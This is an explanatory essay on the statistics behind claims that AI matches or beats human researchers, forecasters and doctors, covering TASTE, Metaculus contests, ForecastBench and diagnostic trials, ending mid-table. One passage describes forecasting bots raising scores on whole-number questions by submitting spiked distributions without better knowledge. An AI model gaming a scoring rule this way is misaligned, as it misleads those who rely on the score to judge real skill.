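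If Fable 5 came first partly by luck, its true accuracy is below 60%, and the researchers' lead is larger than 17 points. The published gap reflects two opposing effects, since picking the best model raises the AI's score and filtering for agreement raises the human score.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, and from 46% to 58% when it scored each proposal without seeing the other. But both tests use the same pairs and answer key, so the second adds less evidence than a test on new pairs would, and Fable 5 was the only model to improve in both. Each 12-point rise also amounts to only 11 pairs. The P value would be about 0.04 if the extra effort corrected 18 answers and spoiled 7, but about 0.12 if it corrected 26 and spoiled 15.

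As a second clue, models whose answers shifted more when the team swapped the order of the two proposals tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.46 across the 19 models. Guessing alone would produce a correlation that strong slightly less than 5% of the time.

The ranking of the models is very unreliable because the best model changes with the prompt. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the team asked for the model's own view instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, level with Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%. When models saw examples of the researchers' judgments along with the scoring guide, Kimi K3 scored highest, at 66%. No model reached 77% in any of these versions. The results suggest that Fable 5 can predict researchers' preferences to some extent, but less well than other researchers can.

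### Researchers who had talked, models that had not

The announcement started an online argument about whether "worse than human researchers" was the right conclusion. One reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments while the models had not, and that the researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussion. A member of the team confirmed both points but thought it more principled to vary how long a model reasons than to stage a discussion between models, since a capable model should have better ways to use its thinking time than imitating a conversation. The team member also accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The announcement had left out this qualification because each label took only two people and less than an hour. The reader urged a change of wording because people following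 the debate about AI and research taste would take the sentence as a verdict.

The human score comes from people who had talked to a colleague. When Baig and colleagues applied the same confidence and score-gap filters to the researchers' solo judgments, agreement was only 59% for proposals from different prompts and 46% for proposals from the same prompt. These figures aren't quite a solo researcher's score on TASTE, since the answers being matched were also solo judgments, but they give no reason to think that one researcher working alone for a few minutes would score close to 77%.

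Discussion also appeared to raise agreement, while simple pooling did not. Among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion, 57% when the team averaged the two partners' solo scores, and 68% after the partners had talked. The last figure is based on only 58 comparisons and has an interval of about 56% to 80%, so even the benefit of talking is uncertain. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements they classified to one person having misread the proposal, a mistake that partners can correct by talking but not by averaging their scores. It is an open question whether two copies of a model would catch each other's mistakes in the same way.

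Another reader thought both sides were too limited, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote few tokens and could not search the web. More time might help either side, so this objection favours neither.

### The November rerun

Sarah Wang ran newer models on TASTE in November 2026. Her *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower. The result suggests that the gap had not closed, even though these models were far ahead of Fable 5's contemporaries on many other tasks.

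A score below 50% can come from random guessing or from a consistent bias. On 92 pairs, a coin-flipper scores below 50% almost half the time, so at least one of three coin-flippers probably would. Chance remains a plausible explanation until the score falls to about 39%. A score that stays well below 50% on many pairs means that the model's preferences tend to be the opposite of the researchers', usually because it consistently rewards something that they ignore or dislike. In the original study, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on the same-prompt pairs when they were given the prompt, and four of them scored just 22%. Their attachment to the prompt would explain this. A model with that fault may be easier to improve than one that guesses, because removing a single bias could correct many wrong answers.

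### A result that pointed the other way

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, where two of the three TASTE researchers work, had published an apparently opposite finding in *When AI builds itself*. Researchers searched real work sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a person working with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person chose better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

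There were 129 such moments, so the interval for Mythos Preview runs from about 56% to 72%, and sampling error alone can't explain its lead. The way the moments were selected can explain it, because the person was known to have chosen badly in every one. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. In a footnote, it reports the same test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been strong, where the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

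Whether Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall depends on how often they take detours. If it wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time elsewhere, and detours make up a share *d* of all decisions, its overall win rate is

0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*),

which reaches 50% only when *d* is about 68%. Researchers would have to be going astray at two decisions out of three. The 20% figure covers the models as a group, so Mythos Preview may do somewhat better than that, but it would need to do a great deal better to change the conclusion.

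The personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how Anthropic chose the moments but still concludes that at 50% "a human researcher's taste is no longer better than the AI's". Fifty per cent would mark equality on a random sample of decisions, but even a fairly poor adviser could reach it on a sample of people's mistakes.

TASTE kept cases in which a researcher was confident, which raised the human score, while Anthropic's main test kept cases in which a researcher had gone wrong, which lowered it. Anthropic's selection does little harm to its stated purpose of tracking progress between models, because every model faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence than the 64% by itself.

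The two tests also measure different abilities. A model might be good at suggesting what to try after a training run crashes but bad at predicting which four-month project an experienced colleague would fund. And the judge in Anthropic's test knew the result of the person's step, but nobody had tried the model's step.

In *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) were more careful about drawing conclusions from a small gap. They were quite confident that the leading models of the time did not have superhuman taste, but thought it "dicey" to say that models were clearly worse than people.

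### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Baig and colleagues write that most models perform within two standard deviations of chance. This doesn't show that those models were guessing, which would be a claim of parity with chance. Kimi K3, for example, scored 59%, with an interval of about 49% to 69%. That interval includes both 50%, which is chance, and 68%, the bottom of the researchers' own range. The data are therefore consistent with Kimi K3 having no taste at all or nearly as much as a low estimate of the researchers'.

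Significance tests start from the assumption that there is no difference, and a small study is less likely than a large one to produce enough evidence to reject it. Small studies therefore make it easier to claim that AI matches experts, or that it does no better than guessing.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that they will still count as equal. They then run two one-sided tests. One assumes that the AI is worse by at least the margin, and the other assumes that it is better by at least the margin. If the data reject both assumptions at the 5% level, the researchers can declare the two sides equivalent. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points, four outcomes are possible:

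| Gap (90% interval) | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (−2 to 4) | No | Yes |
| 1 point (−11 to 13) | No | No |
| 3 points (2 to 4) | Yes | Yes |
| 12 points (8 to 16) | Yes | No |

Only the first row fits the everyday idea of a draw. The result in the second row tells us almost nothing, yet it is the one most often reported as parity. In the third row, the difference is real, but the researchers decided beforehand that a difference of that size didn't matter.

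A claim that AI is *at least* as good as experts needs only one of the two tests, the one that rules out the AI being worse by the margin or more. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test.

Showing that two sides perform equally well takes a lot of data. Suppose each side answers about 60% of questions correctly, on separate sets of questions. A study needs about 1,650 questions per side to have an 80% chance of confirming that they are within 5 points of each other, and about 1,500 to have the same chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. Fewer are enough if both sides answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard, but no study with 92 pairs, let alone 31 questions, can establish that two sides are within a few points of each other.

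The equivalence margin, the largest gap that still counts as parity, is a choice, and a loose margin can make almost anything equivalent. It should depend on how people will use the answers, and it should be smaller than any difference that people already treat as important. A claim of parity with top forecasters on a leaderboard such as ForecastBench means little without a stated margin.

### Thirty-one questions and a margin of 0.081

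An early claim of parity in forecasting shows how an equivalence margin can go wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, asked twelve language models for probabilities on 31 yes-or-no questions and took the median as the forecast of an AI crowd. They compared it with a crowd of human forecasters on the same questions and found no statistically significant difference. They then tested for equivalence, with a margin of 0.081 on the Brier score. The AI crowd passed, and they wrote in the paper's subtitle that the models "rival human crowd accuracy". The models are now long out of date, so only the reasoning is still of interest.

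FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, published a critique in which it worked out which forecasters would count as equal under a margin of 0.081. The human crowd had a Brier score of 0.19. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, only 0.06 worse, so a forecaster who knows nothing would count as the crowd's equal. A perfect forecaster, who scores 0, would count as equal to one who gives about 72% to everything that happens and 28% to everything that doesn't. Superforecasters, people picked for their outstanding records, would count as equal to participants as a whole, although their pooled forecasts scored 0.146 in the results FutureSearch cites, against 0.195 for all participants.

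FutureSearch disclosed a commercial interest in the question, since cheap and simple AI forecasters would make much of its work obsolete. Its arithmetic is correct but proves slightly less than it seems to, because passing an equivalence test requires the whole interval, not just the observed gap, to fit inside the margin. If the gap between two forecasters varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 90% interval on 31 questions would extend about 0.06 either side of the observed gap. Someone who always said 50% would then have an interval of roughly 0 to 0.12, which extends beyond the 0.081 margin, and would fail the test. The margin is still far too wide, because it treats a true gap of 0.06 as negligible. In a larger study, the same forecaster could have passed as equivalent to the crowd.

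Schoenegger and colleagues have a reasonable defence on several points. Their preregistered analysis included a comparison with the 50% benchmark, and the AI crowd beat it, so their data show that the forecasts contained some information. A difference can be significant and still fall inside a margin, as in the third row of the table above, so FutureSearch is not strictly right to call that result incompatible with the margin. Schoenegger and colleagues also presented the equivalence test as exploratory, and they took the margin from a common convention for a medium-sized effect instead of choosing a number that suited them.

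The problem is the convention, which defines a medium effect as half a standard deviation. The margin therefore grows with the spread of the scores, regardless of how much a difference of that size would matter to someone using the forecasts. Halawi and colleagues used a much finer scale in a paper from the same year. As FutureSearch points out, they described a Brier difference of more than 0.02 as a large margin. With the same standard deviation of 0.2, a study would need about 860 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally good forecasters were within 0.02 of each other.

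## AI against expert forecasters

Later in 2024, Phan, Khoja and colleagues announced that AI "can predict the future at a superhuman level". For their paper, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, they had GPT-4o look up news and give probabilities for 177 Metaculus questions. The announcement had more than half a million views within two days, according to FutureSearch.

### Superhuman after recalibration

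The model's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0999, slightly worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.0952. Its score improved to 0.0934, better than the crowd's, only after Phan and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts by Platt scaling. This method converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by one constant, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. With a multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, for example, 80% becomes 89% and 20% becomes 11%.

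Recalibration is a normal part of an AI forecasting system, and it does no harm if the constants come from other questions. The objection is that the crowd's forecasts weren't recalibrated too. FutureSearch suggests checking whether the model would still win if they had been. The answer matters a lot for claims that the model is "superhuman", because a cautious crowd might have gained as much from recalibration as the model did. It matters less to someone who just wants the better of two available forecasts, since the crowd's forecast comes without recalibration.

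The final lead of 0.0018 was tiny. For a lead of that size to be significant on 177 questions, the gap between the model's and the crowd's scores would need a standard deviation of no more than about 0.012 across questions. If two forecasters give 80% and 75% to an event that happens, their scores already differ by 0.0225. Both the final lead and the model's original deficit of 0.0047 may well have been noise.

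Critics also suspected that answers had leaked into the test. The questions had already resolved, so a news article with a wrong date could give away the outcome. Halawi reported that the result didn't hold on another set of questions. FutureSearch points out that Halawi's own paper also overstated its result, though less seriously. Its abstract describes the system as near the human crowd, but the main result was a Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149, a gap of 0.03, and the paper treated differences of more than 0.02 as large. FutureSearch itself had to withdraw a mistaken claim that Phan and colleagues had compared their model with five random forecasts instead of the crowd.

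### Ninety-nine questions in spring 2026

Live contests avoid leaked answers because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasts are due. Metaculus has run six contests since 2024 in which professional forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, answered some of the same questions as AI bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals forecast a random third of the questions.

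Metaculus compared a team of bots with a team of professionals. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals weren't given. Choosing bots by how well they did on the shared questions would have favored those that were merely lucky. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The test conditions differed in ways that could help either side. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days and couldn't see anyone else's forecast, but they could use late news that a professional who forecast on the first day and never updated would have missed.

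If the bot team gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the professional team gave it probability *p*, then

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b*/*p*),

so a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the main results:

| Reading of the spring contest | Result | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 99 questions | −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37) | Professionals, not significantly |
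| Share of questions won | 64% | Professionals |
| Yes-or-no questions (63) | −2.51 | Professionals |
| Multiple-choice questions (9) | −5.02 | Professionals |
| Numeric questions | +3.47 | Bots |
| Best single bot against the professional team | −4.51 | Professionals |
| Individuals, by total score | Nine of the top ten | Professionals |
| Individuals, by average score | A bot fifth | Professionals in the top four places |

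A mean of −1.25 is a very small gap, equivalent to the bots typically giving the true outcome a 49.4% chance where the professionals gave it 50%. A year earlier the mean was −20.03, equivalent to 41%. Scores varied so much between questions that a contest would need about 1,650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points.

The share of questions won looks like stronger evidence for the professionals, who won about 63 of the 99. If each side were equally likely to win any question, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.9% of the time. A sceptic could therefore report that the professionals were significantly ahead, even though Metaculus found no significant difference in the same forecasts. The result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests.

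But a forecaster can win most questions without being more accurate, just by being bolder in the likely direction. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. The professionals win by 13 points if the event happens, and the bots win by 41 if it doesn't. When such events happen three times in four, midway between the two forecasts, the professionals win three questions in four, but the average score is almost exactly zero and neither side is better. The 64% may mean that the professionals were bolder or that they were better, and the mean score is the right way to tell which. Metaculus did find that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

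The split by question type offers weak evidence for another possible headline, "bots beat professionals on numbers". The +3.47 appears to cover only the 21 numeric questions with a continuous scale, since the three averages don't combine to −1.25 if it covers all 27. In mid-2025 the bots did worse on numeric questions (−23.2) than on yes-or-no questions (−14.8), so there was no earlier sign of a particular strength with numbers. Metaculus tells readers not to give the split much credence.

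When the answer to a numeric question must be a whole number, a bot can also raise its score without any better idea of the answer by submitting a forecast with a spike on every whole number and nothing in between. People can't easily do the same because they have to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. When Metaculus noticed such questions, it converted them to a format that removes the advantage.

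### Nine of the top ten

Metaculus also ranked the professionals and bots as individuals on the shared questions. Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, which makes the professionals' lead look large, although the teams were nearly level.

Part of the explanation may be that the professionals could see each other's forecasts. Each professional's forecast could include some of the benefit of pooling, while the bots got that benefit only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. Pooling two to ten bots raised the score against the professional team from −4.51 to around −2. The best result came from a team of four, so someone choosing the team size afterwards could have made the bots look slightly better. The individual table shows that people who could consult colleagues outscored single bots, but it is weak evidence about what one person working alone could do.

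The ranking also depends on whether scores are totals or averages. The bot Preseen-Chestnut came 15th by total score but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average score of 23.16 was the fifth highest among the top 20 forecasters, ahead of six of the ten professionals. If it had kept that average on all 99 questions, it would have come fifth by total.

Metaculus ranks by total because a forecaster can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. That is a good reason, since even with 71 questions, the 95% interval for Preseen-Chestnut's average is wide, from 11 to 35. But technical failures and late entry also lower a bot's total, and they have nothing to do with judgment. Someone choosing a bot would care about both the total and the average.

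The claim that professionals took "nine of the top ten" places happens to hold for both total and average scores among those 20 forecasters, because switching to averages replaces one bot in the top ten with another. The claim that "nine of ten professionals beat every bot" holds only for total scores, since four of them did so by average score.

### Summer 2026 and two kinds of P value

In the summer contest, on questions from May to August, the professionals' lead fell to 0.26 points. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, down from nine, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Wilson also reports that when Metaculus pooled all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the bot team scored −12.08. This contest therefore shows professionals either level with bots or far ahead of them, depending on whether "bots" means the best ten or all of them.

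The P values from the two contests are not comparable as published. The spring report gives 0.247 and the summer report 0.935, which looks like a large move towards equality. But the spring figure is one-sided. It is the chance that equal teams would produce a lead this large for the professionals. The summer figure is two-sided, so it also counts leads of that size for the bots. Doubling the spring figure gives 0.494, and halving the summer one gives about 0.47:

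| Contest | Professionals' lead | One-sided P | Two-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 0.247 | 0.494 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.935 |

A one-sided test is legitimate for assessing whether professionals are still ahead, and a two-sided test for assessing whether either side is. The choice doesn't change the verdict here, but if the spring P value had been 0.04 on the one-sided test, it would have decided whether the professionals' lead counted as significant.

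The summer result is also weaker evidence of equality than it looks. A lead of 0.26 with a two-sided P value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, against 1.8 in spring, so the summer interval runs from roughly −6.5 to 6. It is centred closer to zero than the spring interval but rules out less because it is much wider. The spring result is better evidence that the two sides were within five points of each other.

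### Thirty-third place in the Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete on one leaderboard, on about fifty questions per season. Metaculus entered one of its own simple bots, each built on a single model and a standard prompt, in three successive Cups:

| Cup | Rank | Among all entrants | Among those who answered over 75% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th | Top 7% of 551 | Top 73% of 51 |
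| Autumn 2025 | 23rd | Top 4% of 539 | Top 55% of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd | Top 3% of 1,130 | Top 61% of 54 |

The spring bot ranked in the top 3% of all entrants but only in the top 61% of frequent forecasters. The bots improved every season when compared with all entrants, but the spring bot did worse than the autumn one when compared with frequent forecasters. The number of entrants had doubled, mostly because of people who answered few questions, so a fall from 23rd to 33rd place was still an improvement in percentile rank.

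The entrants who answered most of the questions are a better human benchmark for a claim about skill than everyone who signed up. The bot had the same rank in both groups, so everyone who beat it was in the smaller one. The other thousand or so entrants had little chance of beating it because the Cup ranks people by total points. The bot did finish in the top 3% of everyone who signed up, but that figure measures persistence as well as skill.

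The verdict on that Cup also depends on which AI is compared with the humans. A specialised system from the forecasting company Preseen came third, thirty places above Metaculus's own bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, noted that people took the top two places, and it concluded that humans and AI were in "a statistical dead heat". Luck matters a great deal over fifty questions, so the contest is a poor test of whether humans and AI forecast equally well.

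An AI system won the summer Cup for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with Preseen, gives the standings on 20 August. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and then two more bots. AI held five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

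How surprising it is for bots to take the top two places depends on the number of serious entrants on each side. If 30 people and 30 bots were equally good and their luck was independent, this would happen about 25% of the time. With ten bots and 50 people, the chance would be 2.5% under the same assumptions. Bots built on the same models also make similar mistakes and have similar luck, so the second place adds less evidence than it would if the two systems were unrelated.

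Individual rankings are unstable. For example, laertes qualified for the bot team in spring but finished outside the top 20 on the 99 questions shared with the professionals. A few months later it was leading the Cup. Its maker may have improved it in between, but luck could explain much of the change.

Bots also faced different people in the Cup and the professional contest that summer. Anyone can enter the Cup, while Metaculus selects its professionals for past performance. AI systems could therefore win the Cup in the same season that four professionals outscored every bot in the other contest.

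### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Software generates half of its questions, called dataset questions, from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives one-sided P values of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

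A P value of 0.14 is poor evidence of equality, and the announcement states no equivalence margin, so "parity" means only that the institute didn't find a significant difference. These tests alone can't support the word "likely" in the title.

The Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI win. It added that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical method for bridging the gap since then becomes less reliable over time.

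Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied eight days later with *Not So Fast*. The reply objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays fixed, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. At Good Judgment, superforecasters discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. *Not So Fast* cites research from the Good Judgment Project showing that teams do better than individuals.

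The frozen forecasts weaken the comparison, but it isn't clear which side they favour. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so ForecastBench can't compare their Brier scores directly. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from each forecaster's and compares how each side did relative to the market. This is fair if markets were equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. The comparison favours the superforecasters of 2024 if markets have become more accurate since then, perhaps because good AI systems now trade on them, and it favours the AI systems if the newer questions come from less accurate markets.

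The complaint about individuals is only partly right, because ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which has the benefit of pooling but not of discussion. The Metaculus contests are closer to what Good Judgment wants, because the professionals forecast live on the same questions as the bots and could talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited those contests as evidence that professionals led by a large margin. They did in the four contests up to mid-2025, but their leads in the next two were 1.25 and 0.26.

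Good Judgment also criticizes the market questions. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both could be answered from sports databases and climate records, so they resemble dataset questions, on which AI systems already did well. This is a fair criticism of the institute's argument that market questions need judgment about novel events, though counting how many market questions are like these would strengthen it.

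The weakest part of the reply is its case for superforecasters on US interest rates. The Financial Times tested an AI system on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards and found that it did about as well as the market. Good Judgment answers that its superforecasters gave a 100% chance to the cut of September 2025, while the market stayed in the low 90s. The cut happened, so they got the best possible score for that question. But the Federal Reserve sets rates only about eight times a year, so someone who habitually rounds 93% up to 100% can look more accurate than the market for a long time before the first miss. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence than one meeting, but it gives no scores.

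The institute promised a fresh round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its July comparison rests on forecasts that were two years old.

### Who beats the market price?

Forecasters on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, so a high score may show only that they copied the price. Good Judgment points out that the predictions of an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The superforecasters could see prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

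The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would score. On ForecastBench's published index, a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
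| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models scored about 16 points higher when they saw the market price, and they would have scored higher still by submitting it unchanged. Most of a typical model's score on market questions therefore came from the market. The useful measure of a forecaster's own skill is its margin over the score from copying the price. That margin was 4.7 points for the superforecasters and 5.7 for Cassi.

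Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Many of the 442 are now out of date, so this result reflects the benchmark's history more than the current state of AI.

The test is also slightly harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they had been given, but the test scores them against the price on the day forecasts were due. Forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.077. On the published leaderboard, 34 of 273 entries beat the later price and 69 beat the price shown, so most entries trail even the price they saw.

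Two entries had better Brier scores than the market. Cassi's was better by 0.0220, with an uncorrected P value of 0.004, and the superforecasters' was better by 0.0173, with a P value of 0.017. Dominus argues that these two comparisons don't need a correction for multiple tests, because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier.

That argument works for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human benchmark before anyone had scored them, but it is weaker for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi because it was already at the top on market questions, and Dominus's data include many of the same results. Cassi's P value of 0.004 would not be significant after correcting for even 20 tests.

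Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047, a difference far too small to rank them. The two intervals that Dominus reports imply an interval for the lead of about −0.020 to 0.029, and the superforecasters' result covers only 57 resolved market questions. The news correctly reported that an AI had outranked superforecasters on the leaderboard's market questions for the first time, but that ranking is almost no evidence of whether Cassi or the superforecasters forecast better.

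Dominus also checked whether the mix of questions gave the superforecasters an unfair advantage. The average forecaster does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and the superforecasters had faced a different mix of prices. Adjusting for this changed their margin only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the choice of whether to adjust hardly matters.

### Statements that hold on every reading

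The best bots have clearly improved. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their deficit against Metaculus's professionals shrank by almost 19 points (interval roughly 10 to 28), and by at least 12 points on each of the three question types. Not every bot improved, as the simple entries in the Cup show.

Claims about who is better now are much more fragile. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) stated that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The Cup supports "beat" if its leaderboard is the test, but the professional contests and ForecastBench do not. "Equal" requires a margin within which scores count as equal, and none of these contests set one. Professionals had the better mean score in both 2026 contests, which fits the opposite claim that they are still better, but neither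 lead is significant and the Cup result favors AI.

Alexander is right to limit his claim to traditional questions. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if one party won an election, and a win on traditional questions doesn't show otherwise.

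More contests of the same size may not produce a clear winner. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. If both sides are near such a limit, their scores will differ mainly because of luck, and the choice of metric will continue to determine which side is reported as the winner.

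Weighting the spring and summer contests by their precision gives the professionals a lead of about 1.0 point, with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1. The interval includes zero, so the direction of the gap is less certain than its size. When a team of professionals gives the true outcome a 50% chance, the pooled forecast of the best bots would typically give it between 48% and 51%.

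## AI against doctors

A medical trial is meant to be judged by its primary outcome, but a more striking secondary result can get the most attention, even when the evidence for it is weaker.

### GPT-4 as a doctor's aid

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose patients. They gave a random half of 50 US doctors a GPT-4 chatbot in addition to their usual reference sources, and the other half only the usual sources. Just over half of the 50 were attending physicians, who have finished their training, and the rest were residents, who were still training. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases, which were based on real patients and had never been made public.

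The primary outcome was a percentage score for reasoning. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The graders didn't know who had used GPT-4. In a secondary analysis, the team ran GPT-4 alone three times on each case.

| | Median score | Lead over doctors without GPT-4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
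| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | – |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 2 points (−4 to 8), P = 0.60 |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 16 points (2 to 30), P = 0.03 |

The trial asked whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses, and it found no significant difference. UVA Health's *Does Chat GPT Improve Doctors' Diagnoses?* (2024), an announcement from one of the hospitals involved, led with that result. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story, took its headline from the last row of the table. Both results can be true, because a tool may outscore doctors and still not help them if they use it badly or ignore it.

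Goh and colleagues submitted the trial's registration on 27 November 2023, two days before the first doctor took part, according to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2023). The entry lists the reasoning score as the primary outcome and time per case as the only secondary outcome, and doesn't mention a comparison with GPT-4 working alone. The published protocol includes that comparison as an exploratory analysis, but it also gives the date the trial ended, so it can't show when the team planned the comparison.

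The paper is open about the status of the result and calls it unexpected, but it is still fairly weak evidence. The P value was 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for just two tests, because the threshold would fall to 0.025. The test conditions also differed, since the researchers refined GPT-4's prompt over several rounds while the doctors got no training in how to prompt it.

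*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the interval for the primary result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that access makes no difference. The 90% interval runs from about −3 to 7 points, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 8 points, the difference the trial was designed to detect, but fail one with a margin of 5.

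A surprising secondary result is a good reason to run another trial. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial prompted by this finding, in which researchers tested a version of GPT-4 they had built to collaborate with doctors.

### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models

Several of the same researchers then compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues reported six experiments in a 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and *Science* published a revised version in April 2026. The 2024 models are now far out of date, but the argument over how to score them is still relevant.

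| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 143 difficult published cases | Earlier AI systems | Correct diagnosis on the model's list in 78% |
| 20 teaching cases, written reasoning | Attendings and residents | Perfect marks on 78 of 80 answers, against 28 and 16 |
| The same cases, dangerous diagnoses listed | Attendings and residents | No significant difference |
| 5 cases on managing a patient | Doctors with usual resources | 89% against 34% |
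| 6 diagnostic cases from the GPT-4 trial | Doctors with usual resources | 97% against 74%, P = 0.055 |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 553 clinicians | Smaller average error on 11 of 12 estimates |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | 2 attendings | 67% against 55% and 50% |

The preprint claimed "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but its results on dangerous diagnoses and the six diagnostic cases don't support this. The *Science* version dropped "superhuman" from the title. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the *Science* version says language models "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning", which fits the data better.

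On the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 led the doctors by 16 points and o1-preview led the same doctors by 20, but only GPT-4's lead was statistically significant. The team had run o1-preview only once per case, so its interval was wider, from −0.4 to 41 points. Statistical significance is therefore a poor basis for concluding that GPT-4 beat the doctors and o1-preview didn't.

Some figures changed between the two versions. The preprint had 79 emergency patients, a management score of 86%, and triage scores of 66% for the model and 54% and 48% for the doctors. The top scorer was the same in both versions.

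### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment had the best design of the six, because doctors and model worked from the same records and the same graders scored both. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected patients admitted to hospital through a Boston emergency room. They gave o1 and two attending physicians the information available at three points: triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor; the end of the emergency doctor's evaluation; and admission. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses, and a list counted as a success if it contained the final diagnosis or something very close.

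Converting the published percentages back into patients shows how small the numbers are:

| Successful lists out of 76 | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67%) | 42 (55%) | 38 (50%) |
| Admission | 62 (82%) | 60 (79%) | 53 (70%) |

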